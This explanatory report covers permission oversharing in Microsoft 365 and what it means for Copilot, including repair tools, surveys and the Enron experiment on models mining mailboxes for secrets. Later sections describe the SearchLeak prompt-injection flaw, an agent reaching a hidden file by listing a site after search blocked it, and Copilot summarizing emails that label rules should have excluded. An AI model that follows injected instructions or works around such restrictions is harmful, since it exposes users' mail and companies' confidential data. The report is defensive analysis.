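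Even the 20 percent share of folders open to everyone may depend heavily on one company. Varonis mentions an insurance firm with 86.4 million folders, 35 percent of them open to everyone. If that firm was part of the sample, it accounted for about 63 percent of the open folders, and the share for the other companies was about 12 percent.

### What the vendors' figures can support

All of these companies sell a remedy for the problem they measure. Varonis ends its 2025 report by offering a free risk assessment, and the 2017 sample included both existing and potential customers. A company that accepts such an offer may already suspect that its permissions are badly managed, which would make the results worse than those of an average company.

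Oso believes its figures understate the problem because its customers care more about security than most companies do. That may be right, but its customers also differ from other companies in size, software and reasons for buying. In Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, chief executive Graham Neray writes that he expected the result.

The security blogger ramimac, who has reviewed drafts of such reports, also argues that a vendor's findings partly measure how well its own product works. Customers who have had a tool for years and still leave sensitive files open may find its warnings confusing or too numerous to handle. In that case, the figures would be a poor guide to companies that use a different tool.

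Employees very likely leave most of their access unused. Oso and Microsoft both found this in different systems, and a company has little reason to track what nobody opens. The evidence that companies overshare many files is decent but less precise, since it depends on how each vendor's software classifies files as sensitive and improperly shared. None of the figures measure harm, such as an employee reading about a colleague's illness or a manager acting on a document they should not have seen.

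The audits also don't show what an AI agent would do with the same access. Oso's report contrasts people who touch 9 percent of the records they can access with an agent that touches 100 percent in seconds, but labels the comparison illustrative. An assistant that answers a question about pay fetches the passages that seem relevant, not every file the user can open.

### What an independent audit would measure

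Government inspectors don't sell software, and they can ask whether people needed the access they had. The inspector general at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) published *Improper Sharing of Sensitive Information on Cloud-Based Collaborative Applications* (2025) after an employee at one of the department's medical centers complained that anyone searching for colleagues on the internal network could find documents and emails with sensitive personal information. These included reference checks, performance awards and information about veterans who were having surgery.

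VA OIG confirmed that people with no business need could open such information. One of the two systems involved was the department's Microsoft 365, according to FedScoop. In January 2025, according to MeriTalk, the inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, another US agency, reported a similar "potential breach" in which everyone who used the agency's systems could open protected files on a network drive. These cases are better evidence of oversharing than a vendor's average, but the veterans' case began with a complaint, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

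An independent audit could combine the inspectors' question with a random sample. The auditor would choose companies whether or not they had bought a security product, pick several hundred sensitive files at random from each, and ask the people responsible for the files who should be able to read them. Comparing the answers with the expanded permissions would give the share of files that are overshared and the number of extra people who can open each one. A full year of logs would show who had read them. This would take far more work than running a scanner, and for abandoned folders there may be nobody to ask.

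The auditor would also need to test the assistant, because a permission list doesn't show what the assistant will find. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025) shows one way to do this. It generates data for an invented company, sets rules on who may know what, and uses a questionnaire to check whether language models follow the rules. In a real company, the auditor could set up one account with the permissions of a new sales hire and another with those of someone who has changed departments twice. The auditor would ask some questions directly about sensitive facts, such as what the head of sales earns, and some ordinary ones, such as how many people the company plans to employ next year.

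Someone who knows the documents would then check each answer and its sources. In the model of expected readers, the direct questions estimate *f*, the chance that a deliberate search succeeds, and the ordinary ones estimate *m*, the chance that an answer reveals a sensitive file by accident. The test needs many questions, because even if 300 ordinary ones produced no exposure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. If 5,000 employees each asked one such question a week, there could be up to 50 exposures a week.

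Employees can run a small version of this test themselves. *It only sees your slice* provides a prompt that asks the assistant to list the sources it searched and flag anything from outside the user's team. According to the guide, a clean result covers only what that user can see that day. The assistant may also be wrong about what it searched, so an auditor should check the system's logs instead.

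A good audit would weigh exposures by how much damage they could do. For overshared documents, the main danger is that someone reads them, but schemes designed for AI agents can rank reading low. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how well defenses restrict AI agents, gives a weight of 1 to an unneeded action that is reversible, such as reading or drafting, and 27 to one that is irreversible and affects other people or money. Oso likewise tells companies to restrict changes, deletions and exports first and treat reading as a lower priority. That order makes sense for an agent that might delete a database.

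The audit also has to count access that people need and don't have, or a company could get a perfect score by locking every file. *Ajar* reports both how many required actions a defense blocks and how many unneeded ones it allows. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users. An auditor could have payroll clerks and project managers ask the assistant the same questions from their own work before and after the company tightens its permissions, to see which ones the assistant can no longer answer.

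## How Microsoft and its customers repair oversharing

An audit gives a company a list of files that too many people can open. Microsoft published instructions for dealing with such files in December 2024, about a year after it released Copilot to large companies. *From Oversharing to Optimization* (alexpozin, 2024), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, described a "deployment blueprint" with three phases. In the optional pilot, a small group of employees gets Copilot, which can search only low-risk sites. In the deployment phase, everyone else gets it while administrators look for overshared sites and restrict them. In the last phase, which has no end date, the company keeps permissions in order. According to Techzine, the pilot was planned to take two to four days and deployment two to four weeks.

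That looks short, given that Microsoft employees said in 2024 that repairs could take years. Administrators can probably contain a company's worst sites within weeks, but correcting the permissions on thousands of sites takes much longer, while employees are already using Copilot. An updated version of *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Ke and Minasyan, 2026) allows for this delay by having administrators apply temporary protections that keep Copilot away from the content between finding the risky sites and fixing them.

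### Finding the risky sites

An administrator starts with a permission report. Microsoft's report can cover about a million sites and shows how many people have access to each, including through groups. Minasyan notes that it counts someone who belongs to several of those groups only once. Since August 2026, administrators have also been able to list the individual files open to the group "everyone except external users", according to Microsoft's *New report on Everyone except external users*. Before that, they could see only which sites used the group. The new list helps most when a single folder on an otherwise private site is open to all staff.

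On 17 November 2026, Microsoft announced the general release of the SharePoint Admin Agent, which takes requests in ordinary language. An administrator can type "Find overshared sites in my tenant" (a tenant is one customer's Microsoft 365 environment) and get a prioritized list, or ask for sites that are inactive or have no owner. This should help small IT departments, which may not have anyone who knows the older reports well.

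Sorting sites by number of readers puts the staff handbook near the top and may leave Ruth's folder, with its 950 readers, far down the list. Administrators therefore also need to know what the files contain. Purview, Microsoft's data-protection software, checks sites for sensitive files and missing labels, but Minasyan explains that its standard weekly assessment covers only the 100 most active sites. Search friction mostly protected files on sites that hardly anyone visited, which this assessment leaves out. An administrator can set up a custom assessment of a rarely visited site, but must already suspect that the site has a problem.

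### Asking the owners

The reports show who has access to files but not who should, so an administrator can send a site's owner an access review, which lists the exposed files so that the owner can correct the permissions. Suppose a company has 5,000 sites and each review takes half an hour. This is a small task when divided among the owners, but two administrators working 1,600 hours a year each would need more than nine months to do it all, and they would know less about the files.

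Ke and Minasyan describe policies that email the owners of inactive sites and can archive a site, or make it read-only, if nobody answers. People can still read the files on a read-only site, so existing oversharing remains, but they can't change or add files, which can prevent new mistakes. If Ruth's site had been read-only in the fifth year, the human resources adviser would have had to save the medical list somewhere else. Because the policies apply to whole sites, they can miss a folder that nobody has opened for years on a busy site like Logistics.

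If a site is too risky to wait for its owner to act, administrators can use restricted access control. They name a group, and only its members can open anything on the site. Everyone else is blocked whatever their existing permissions, even from files that someone shared with them individually. The control is crude because it covers the whole site. If an administrator limited the Logistics site to the logistics team, a finance planner who needed the warehouse files would lose access to them too.

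Until recently, the restriction didn't fully cover search. Microsoft's test in May 2026 showed this when Claude gave an answer about a restricted file. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that its own search results would also follow the restriction.

### Removing company-wide groups and changing default links

Once the owner has reviewed a site, the most effective change is often to remove the "everyone except external users" group. This can reduce the site's readers from the whole staff to the team that runs it. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* rates the effect on employees as "medium", because some of them will rely on the broad access. Administrators can warn people who appear in the recent logs, but will miss anyone who needs the site only once a year.

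Employees also need another way to share files, or they will add the next large group they can find. *Governance in the age of AI*, Microsoft's guide to how its own IT department works, recommends company-wide links. Before Microsoft's employees had these links, they often shared a file with a large security group because they couldn't list everyone who needed it. Everyone in the group could then come across the file through search or Copilot. With a company-wide link, only people who have opened the link can come across the file this way.

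Microsoft admits that security teams often find this advice strange. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step in a Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) warns that such links automatically make information available to Copilot, but doesn't mention that people must redeem them first. The link is clearly better than sharing with a group of 900, but worse than a link for 15 named people, because a recipient can forward it.

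Most employees keep whichever sharing option the software offers first, so the default matters more than advice about sharing. Microsoft no longer makes company-wide links the default for its own staff, though they can still choose them. It has turned these links off for anything labeled "highly confidential", and those created in OneDrive, where employees keep their personal work files, expire automatically.

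### Labels and old files

A sensitivity label can protect a file even if the permissions around it are wrong. The label can encrypt the file so that only certain people can open it, or it can trigger a data loss prevention rule. Such a rule can stop Copilot and its agents from using files with a chosen label in their answers, while employees with permission can still open the files. This protection fails if Copilot ignores the label, as it sometimes did in 2026.

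When a rule blocks Copilot, the user sees a message. Redmond (2026), in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*, reports that companies can now include a link in this message, for instance to an explanation of their rules. A payroll clerk who gets no answer can then find out that the block is deliberate.

People or software must label the files first. Since 2022, companies have been able to set a default label for a document library, but it missed older files that nobody had changed since. *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest* (Redmond, 2026) describes a new policy that labels these files too, if they are Office documents or PDFs. Redmond calls the policy a good idea whose one weakness is that each customer can have only one, covering at most ten sites. A company with 5,000 sites could therefore use it on at most 0.2 percent of them.

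Purview can also label files automatically when it recognizes sensitive information in them. It is better at finding a credit card number than a secret that looks like ordinary text. Microsoft warns that Purview might not recognize the code name of an unannounced product, the kind of secret that Copilot revealed to Adele Vance in the company's demonstration. Someone who knows what the name means has to label such a file.

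The last repair is to delete files that nobody needs. Minasyan recommends policies that automatically delete files nobody has modified recently. Deletion is the only repair that no later mistake in permissions or software can undo. But a signed contract may go unmodified for ten years because it is finished, and Ruth's company kept her folder because auditors might ask for the suppliers' quotes. A company that deletes by date alone will lose documents it needs, so someone has to decide which types of record to exempt.

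### Hiding sites from search

All of these repairs take time, so Microsoft also offers tools that deliberately make files harder to find, as they were before AI search, without changing who can open them.

Restricted SharePoint Search, which Microsoft began to release in April 2024, lets an administrator choose up to 100 sites with permissions in good order. Company-wide search and Copilot then leave out everything else, with some exceptions for each user. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* gives the example of a budgeting site at an invented company. Most employees don't know that the site exists, so its owner never set the permissions properly. When Alex Wilber, a marketing specialist, asks Copilot about budgets, the answer draws on the site. After the administrator turns on the restriction and leaves the site off the list, Copilot gives Alex nothing from it.

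The exceptions are broad. People can still find their own files and emails, files that colleagues shared with them directly, and files they have recently viewed or edited. So if Alex had already opened the budget, Copilot could have kept using it to answer him. The restriction prevents employees from discovering new files, but it does much less to keep Copilot from using files they have already found.

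With Restricted Content Discovery, the administrator instead chooses which sites to hide. Until July 2026, it too made an exception for files that the user had recently viewed, edited or shared. Microsoft then removed the exception and took the Copilot buttons off hidden sites (Microsoft, 2026). Employees with permission can still visit a hidden site, open its files and search within it.

| Tool | What it covers | Who can open the files | What Copilot can find |
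|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted SharePoint Search | All sites except up to 100 | Same people as before | Listed sites, and files the user has recently used or received |
| Restricted Content Discovery | Chosen sites | Same people as before | Nothing on those sites |
| Restricted access control | Chosen sites | Only a named group | Everything the group's members may open |

In the model of expected readers, 5,000 people had access to the redundancy file. With an assistant, 300 of them read it after looking for it and another 30 came across it by accident. If the company hides the site, Copilot no longer draws on it, so the accidental readers disappear. If one in ten employees still looks for the file and 1 percent of those find it by browsing, it has 5 readers instead of 330. Because ordinary search also leaves out the site, the file may now be harder to find than it was before Copilot.

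If the company limits access to the 20 people who need the file, they can still use Copilot to work with it, but the administrator has to know who they are. Hiding the site from Copilot doesn't require knowing this, so it is useful in an emergency. It is a poor permanent fix because the 20 people lose Copilot's help along with everyone else.

Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that hiding too many sites can make Copilot's answers inaccurate or incomplete. *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step* recommends hiding any site that seems doubtful and restoring it to search if employees need it. That is reasonable at the start of a rollout, when few people have licenses and a single leak of salary data could turn staff against Copilot. But the people who notice a missing answer are rarely the ones who decide what to hide. Once a site is hidden and no longer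 a worry, its owner also has less reason to correct its permissions or bring it back into search.

The July 2026 change made this choice harder. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) describes the old exception for recent files as a corner case and says its removal is unlikely to have a dramatic effect. That is probably right for most employees, but the exception had let Copilot keep finding files for teams that work on a hidden site every day.

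Hiding a site also protects it only against search tools that follow the setting. Heil (2026), in *Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn’t Stop Your Agents*, reports a small test in which an agent's searches failed to find a hidden file, but the agent then reached it by listing the site's contents. The setting isn't available for OneDrive, and on a site with more than 500,000 items it can take over a week to take full effect.

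Microsoft has presented both tools as ways to buy time for reviewing permissions. It described Restricted SharePoint Search as a short-term solution and is now withdrawing it. According to Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026), customers have been unable to turn it on since 31 July 2026, and it will stop working on 31 January 2027. Microsoft won't transfer customers' settings to the newer tool. If a company has relied on the restriction and does nothing, employees may be able to find its hidden files again when it stops working.

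Berry (2026) points out in *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027* that the replacement may require extra licenses. The old restriction came with ordinary SharePoint plans, while the new one is part of a set of tools that Microsoft includes with Copilot. Most companies that restricted search because of Copilot should already have the license. They still have to decide which sites to hide, and a company that listed 100 safe sites may never have looked at the others.

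### How Microsoft's IT department does it

In a guide to its own practice, Microsoft tells customers that security through obscurity "doesn't cut it" and describes how it tries to get permissions right from the moment employees create a workspace, such as a SharePoint site or a Teams channel. Any full-time employee can create one without asking the IT department. Microsoft's reason is that employees who have to wait for IT will send attachments or use a space that is open to too many people. Johnson and colleagues make a similar argument for easy sharing.

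New workspaces start locked, so only the owner and members can open them. The owner has to unlock a workspace before sharing it more widely. The owner also labels the workspace "general", "confidential" or "highly confidential", and new files in it get the same label unless someone changes it. The IT department deletes workspaces that have no label.

Every six months, a full-time employee has to confirm that the workspace is still needed, that its label and sharing settings are right, and that every member needs access. If nobody does, Microsoft treats the workspace as abandoned and may delete it, though it keeps an archived copy for a long time in case someone needs it. Files that the legal department has put on hold are exempt.

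The threat of deletion gives owners a reason to respond. The administrators in the study by Bauer and colleagues had no such reason, and they put off checking their access lists. But the threat doesn't make owners check carefully, because an owner who wants to keep a workspace can confirm a list of 950 names as quickly as a list of eight.

Even these rules might have missed the problem with Ruth's folder. Her successor would have had to confirm the Logistics site, but the site's member list could have been correct, since the 950 people had access through a group added to one folder. Microsoft also looks for sites that share highly confidential data with more than 5,000 people, but Ruth's folder would not have reached that threshold.

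Microsoft's checks on individual files would have had a better chance with the medical list. When the software finds a sensitive file that breaks the rules, it assigns the problem to whoever last changed it. Here, that was the human resources adviser, who knew what the list contained. If nobody acts quickly, Microsoft's data protection team can quarantine the file. But these steps depend on the software recognizing a list of warehouse workers and their conditions as sensitive.

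Microsoft writes that these automatic checks catch "the 1% of edge cases where problems might arise". Microsoft may not mean the figure literally, but 1 percent of the 5 million business-critical files at Concentric AI's average company would be 50,000 files.

Other companies can copy Microsoft's rules more easily than its resources. Microsoft makes the tools, was the first large company to deploy Copilot, and has separate teams for data protection, governance and legal questions. It also had to develop the system through what it calls extensive experimentation. The locked workspace is the easiest part to copy because it takes one change to a default and no further work from the owner, but it doesn't change sites that already exist.

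### How many companies complete a review

Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026) suggests that most companies have fewer people for this work. The research firm Censuswide surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers for Syskit between May and July 2026, at American or British organizations with at least 500 employees. Half the organizations had only one or two people managing their use of Microsoft 365, and only 16 percent had a system of data ownership that worked in practice. Companies without such a system have no reliable person to send an access review to.

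Poireault (2026) reports in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* that 76 percent of respondents had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, but only 43 percent had completed a thorough review of permissions beforehand. The rest had done a partial review or none. It is unclear whether the 43 percent refers to all respondents or only to those with an AI tool. Either way, a random sample of this size would put the true share between about 37 and 49 percent.

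Syskit sells software for managing permissions, so it benefits from a low figure. But the respondents were judging their own work, and some may have called a review thorough when it wasn't. ShareGate, another company that sells Microsoft 365 tools, commissioned a survey of 850 IT and security leaders in seven countries in March 2026, with similar results. According to HCAMag's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data*, 86 percent had cleaned up some content before deploying AI, but only about half had reviewed content and permissions across the whole organization.

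A company can review its riskiest sites first and hide the others from Copilot until it gets to them. ShareGate therefore goes too far when it argues that partial clean-ups leave gaps because AI indexes everything it can access, regardless of rollout phases. An incomplete review is a sensible stage in Microsoft's blueprint, but it becomes dangerous if the company stops there, and neither survey shows how many did.

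In Syskit's survey, 91 percent of respondents were also confident that AI would surface only content that users are authorized to see, yet 58 percent said that some departments could open confidential content they shouldn't see. Both answers can be true if "authorized" means having permission in the system.

In 41 percent of the organizations, some SharePoint sites were open to all staff. Microsoft's reports make this fault one of the easiest to find, so its persistence suggests that companies lack time or willing owners more than tools. Only 4 percent could produce a complete access report within an hour, and 55 percent would need a day or longer. An hour is a demanding test, but a company that can't produce the report at all can't tell whether its repairs are working.

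In the same survey, 39 percent of organizations reported a confirmed security incident or data exposure in the past two years that they traced to wrong settings or excessive access. Companies rarely announce such incidents, so surveys may be one of the few sources on them. The question covered far more than Copilot, though, and would include a break-in by an outsider through a badly configured account. Syskit's published results don't compare companies that had completed a review with those that hadn't, so they don't show whether reviews prevented incidents.

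No company or researcher seems to have published measurements from before and after a repair. Microsoft writes that it tracks its own improvement over time but gives no figures. Many customers could not make the comparison. CoreView found that 37 percent of the organizations it surveyed wrongly believed that Microsoft automatically backs up their Microsoft 365 settings, and another 11 percent had no backup. Unless they kept some other record, those organizations can't look up what their permissions were before the repair.

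A company that still uses Restricted SharePoint Search could measure part of this when the feature retires on 31 January 2027. It could place harmless test documents on several restricted sites and have the same employees ask Copilot the same questions before and after that date. If nobody changed a permission in between, any difference in what Copilot found would come almost entirely from search friction.

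## Two Copilot security failures in 2026

Even if a company corrected every permission on its sites, Copilot could still use information it should not have used. In January 2026, customers noticed Copilot Chat summarizing confidential emails that their rules should have blocked it from using. In June, security researchers disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw that could have let an outsider take data through an employee's Copilot. Oversharing caused neither problem, but it would have made an attack through SearchLeak much more damaging.

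### Confidential emails in Sent Items and Drafts

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how Copilot Chat responds when a data loss prevention rule for emails labeled "Confidential" works. When asked about "Project Bunny", an invented project mentioned in a labeled test email, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

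On 21 January 2026, customers first reported that Copilot Chat was summarizing labeled emails despite such rules. In a 3 February advisory, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected. On 10 February, Microsoft told customers that it was rolling out a fix across its servers and expected to finish by its next update on 24 February. It had not disclosed how many users the error affected, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft 365's buggy Copilot 'Chat' has been summarizing confidential emails*.

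The error may be older than the first report. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros wanted Microsoft to explain whether the error had always existed or came from a recent change. The site also questioned Microsoft's testing, since every confidential email someone sends ends up in Sent Items.

A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* said that the error gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorized to see, and that users had written the emails themselves. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that Copilot could presumably read whole threads, including other people's replies, but the user would normally have received those too.

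Microsoft's claim is therefore probably correct, but the rule was supposed to keep Copilot from using the emails for anyone, even people allowed to read them. Suppose a manager emails a lawyer about dismissing an employee and later asks Copilot to draft a staffing update for the department. If the rule works, Copilot leaves the email out. During the error, a sentence about the dismissal could have ended up in the draft, and the manager might have sent it without noticing, showing the department information it wasn't authorized to see.

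The spokesperson also said that Microsoft's "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". That is a fair description of the access controls. The data protection policies were still in the settings, but Copilot was not following them in two folders.

Customers could do little about this. In *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*, Banerjee (2026) asked on Microsoft's forum how vulnerable the company's protections were. Vasil Michev, a volunteer moderator, replied that nothing can protect a customer's data from changes to the provider's code, deliberate or not. He suggested that worried customers supply their own encryption key. That wouldn't have helped here, because Copilot can still return items encrypted this way, according to Microsoft's documentation.

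Stronger encryption can keep Copilot out of files, according to *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026). With Double Key Encryption, the company keeps one of two keys, so Microsoft can't open the file alone. A label can also encrypt a file without granting the right to extract its text, which stops Copilot from summarizing it anywhere. But people can't copy text from the file either, so Bertram recommends this only for a few files that software must never read.

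### SearchLeak

On 15 June 2026, the data-security company Varonis disclosed a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), a single click on a specially made link could have let an attacker use an employee's Copilot to find and steal that person's emails, meeting details and one-time login codes, as well as private company files. ThaiCERT warned in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) that phishing filters might not catch the link, because it led to a genuine Microsoft address.

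The attack relied partly on prompt injection, in which an outsider gets instructions into an AI system and the system follows them as if they came from its user. The Next Web reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Microsoft fixed it before Varonis published, and customers didn't have to install anything, according to Collab365's *SearchLeak pushes Copilot permission cleanup up the list*.

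Varonis described what an attacker could have taken, not an actual theft. It also profits from alarming findings, but Microsoft's rating supports Varonis's view that the flaw was serious.

Permission filtering would have worked normally during such an attack, because the filter checks whose account a request comes from, not whether that person meant to make it.

The attack could also have exposed one-time login codes. Many services email these codes so that a stolen password isn't enough to get in, but an attacker who could read the victim's mailbox through Copilot could have read them too. Codes from an app on the victim's phone would not have been exposed, because they never pass through the mailbox.

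Rules based on labels should have limited the damage, but only for labeled files and only if the rules were working. If a rule stops Copilot from using a file for the victim, it should also stop Copilot from using that file for someone impersonating the victim.

The fix closed one flaw, but similar ones can appear. Varonis found another that could expose Copilot users' data through a link, and Microsoft patched it in August, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). That month, Asböck's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) described a new setting, off by default, that stops Copilot from using emails from outside the organization in its answers. The setting makes it harder to reach Copilot with instructions hidden in an email, but it wouldn't have stopped SearchLeak,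 which used a link.

### How the victim's access limits the loss

An attacker using SearchLeak could have taken only what the victim could open. Even in a company with perfect permissions, that includes the victim's mailbox, which may be the worst loss. How much else the attacker could have taken depends on the access the victim had built up over the years.

At the invented logistics company, 950 people could open the list of warehouse workers' medical conditions, but only seven needed it. An outsider who tricked any of the other 943 into clicking could have had Copilot search for health information and might have received the list, even if that employee had never heard of the folder.

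Oversharing also gives an attacker more people to try. Suppose an attacker sends the link to a whole company and each employee independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of clicking. If *N* people can open a file, the chance that at least one of them clicks is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^*N*

For the redundancy file on a public site, *N* is 5,000 and the chance is 99.3 percent. If the company limits access to 20 people, the chance falls to about 2 percent. These figures are upper limits because the attacker would still need Copilot to find the file. The company can make this reduction without knowing that the flaw exists.

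Sensitive documents also used to be harder for an outsider to find than for an employee. Someone who broke into an account at an unfamiliar company had to work out where it kept its secrets, and might be caught while looking. Copilot can search by meaning, so an attacker who controls it doesn't need to know the names of the company's folders or projects.

Collab365 observes that many small IT teams had planned to finish cleaning up permissions after their Copilot rollout. It makes a sound argument for doing this sooner, but doing so would not have prevented the attack or protected the victim's mailbox. The cleanup also would not have affected the email error, because people need access to the emails they write.

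### Gaps in label-based exclusion

The rule that failed in January also has gaps when it works as designed. Bertram gives the example of an analyst who can open confidential board papers because someone added a project group to the library three years earlier. If the company has labeled the papers "Highly Confidential" but has no rule that refers to the label, Copilot will still summarize them for the analyst.

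Unlabeled files are the largest gap, because the rule has no label to match. Microsoft's *information protection and governance* acknowledges that AI tools can use files that nobody has opened in years, and that protection policies can't act on files that a company never classified.

Microsoft recently raised the limit on automatic labeling from 100,000 to 500,000 files a day for each customer. At that rate, labeling all 15.2 million files at Concentric AI's average company would take about one month instead of five. But a higher limit doesn't help with files the software fails to recognize as sensitive.

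A labeled file can also reveal information through its title. Microsoft says in its documentation that a blocked file can still appear among an answer's citations, although Copilot doesn't use its content. An employee who sees the title "Warehouse closure, March" may learn about the closure without opening the file.

Other gaps depend on how old an email is, where a file is stored and how it reaches Copilot:

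- **Older emails:** the rule covers only emails sent on or after 1 January 2025, according to Microsoft (2025).
- **Files stored elsewhere:** until mid-2026, the rule covered files in SharePoint and OneDrive but not those on an employee's laptop. Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026) gave June as the expected date for closing this gap.
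- **Files in prompts:** Copilot doesn't check files that employees upload or link to in their requests, as Hoitingh (2026), in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, warned in December. An employee whose request Copilot has refused may be able to attach the same file and ask again. This exposes nothing new to the employee, but it defeats a rule meant to keep the file away from AI.

Bertram notes that the rule requires one of Microsoft's more expensive plans or an add-on, so a company on a cheaper plan can buy Copilot without being able to restrict it this way. A separate label setting stops Copilot from using a file's content in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, but not in Teams or Copilot Chat.

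### The control planned for Cowork

These gaps matter more for Cowork, Microsoft's agent for long, multi-step tasks across several applications. Like Copilot, it can use only what its user can open. *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Hoitingh, 2026) reported in November that the existing rules for labeled files and emails now cover Cowork too.

When Cowork writes a document from labeled files, the document automatically gets the most restrictive of their labels, according to Microsoft. If none of the files has a label, the new document doesn't inherit one. An employee who asks for a planning report could then receive one that contains sensitive details and send it to colleagues without a label to warn them or trigger a rule.

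Microsoft plans a control that would keep sensitive files and emails out of Cowork's answers even if they are unlabeled. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date for both the preview and the general release. That would leave customers little time to test the control, but Hoitingh advises treating such dates as "planning signals, not commitments". Microsoft has announced similar protection for Copilot that would also check files attached or linked in prompts, starting with a preview the same month.

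The control for Cowork works only if Microsoft's software has already classified the file or email as sensitive. For older files, Microsoft is adding repeat scans that run when its detection improves or a customer changes what counts as sensitive. In Microsoft's example, a scan finds credit card numbers in an old customer contract, and a rule then keeps Copilot from using the contract. Like automatic labeling, the control will probably miss secrets that look like ordinary text, so companies will still need people to label such material and correct its permissions.

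### Telling the faults apart

When Copilot reveals something it shouldn't, an investigator can check whether the user really made the request, whether the user should have been able to open the document, and whether a rule should have stopped Copilot from using it. One incident can involve more than one fault, for example when an attacker uses a victim's assistant to reach an overshared file.

| Fault | Example | What failed | What still worked | Who can fix it |
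|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access granted too widely | The medical list that 950 people could open | The folder's permissions | Permission filtering, which followed the wrong permissions correctly | The company |
| A restriction that failed | The email error of January 2026 | The label rule, in two folders | Permissions, and the rule in other folders | Microsoft |
| A legitimate user's assistant turned against them | SearchLeak | The barrier between an outsider's instructions and the user's own | Permissions, which limited the loss to what the victim could open | Microsoft can fix the flaw, and the company can reduce what each victim can open |

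## What language models find when they read everything in reach

An outsider who takes over an employee's AI assistant can reach everything that employee is allowed to open. Most of it is dull, and until recently a person had to read through it to find the damaging parts. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could do that reading, using the emails of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 amid an accounting scandal.

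### The Enron experiment

The Enron collection contains half a million emails that 150 employees sent and received. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two universities, imagined a criminal who had broken into a victim's computer. Such criminals usually lock the files and demand a ransom, whoever the victim is. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could find what each victim would pay most to keep quiet.

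The researchers sorted the emails into 150 sets, one for each employee, and gave them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. They asked it only to describe everyone the employee was emailing. For one trader, the model listed a woman who seemed to be his wife, because they discussed groceries and errands. It also listed a coworker with whom he flirted and arranged secret meetings, and wrote that this "appears to be an extramarital affair". The researchers say this conclusion was correct.

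The clues were spread over many messages, so searching for a word like "affair" might have found nothing. The permissions were also correct, since the trader was entitled to read his own mail. The experiment shows what anyone who gets control of an ordinary mailbox can learn from it.

Calculating the model's error rate would take more than one correct discovery. It would require knowing how many of the other 149 employees had similar secrets and how often the model mistook a friendship for a romance. The Enron emails have also been public for more than twenty years, so the model may have seen them in training, which could have made the task easier than with an unfamiliar company's mail.

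Carlini and colleagues do report accuracy for simpler searches, some of them in other collections:

| Search | Older software | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords in the Enron emails | Just over 300, with just under 70 percent precision | Over 600, with over 95 percent precision |
| Social security numbers in scanned government files on the Kennedy assassination | 142 found | 708 found, plus 59 false alarms |
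| Sensitive financial images among a million from the web | Not compared | 12 found, plus 198 false alarms |

Precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, was high for passwords but only about 6 percent for the images. A blackmailer can tolerate false alarms because he loses only the time spent checking them. But in an office, a wrong answer about a colleague can do harm if the person who asked believes it.

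The older software in the password test, a data loss prevention tool, did even worse in some other languages. When the researchers translated a sample of the documents, it found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, less than a tenth as many as in English. The language model's count varied by no more than 6 percent between languages. A multinational that checks its files with such a tool could therefore miss documents that its employees' AI assistants can find and interpret.

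The researchers also gave a Google model 680 recordings of Enron phone calls, about 23 hours in all. The search cost at most $15 and turned up three conversations that clearly incriminated the company. In one, a caller asks someone to "get a little creative and come up with the reason to go down". According to the model's output, the two men seemed to be faking a shutdown to manipulate the energy supply. An auditor could use the model to find fraud like this, though the same ability also exposes a trader's private life.

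### What the search costs now

Finding the passwords cost $1.50 with the older tool and $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable language models. Running the relationship search on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, because only Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the affair reliably. Carlini and colleagues thought some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but expected prices to fall. They pointed out that GPT-4o mini was over 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 had been at launch, and better at finding passwords.

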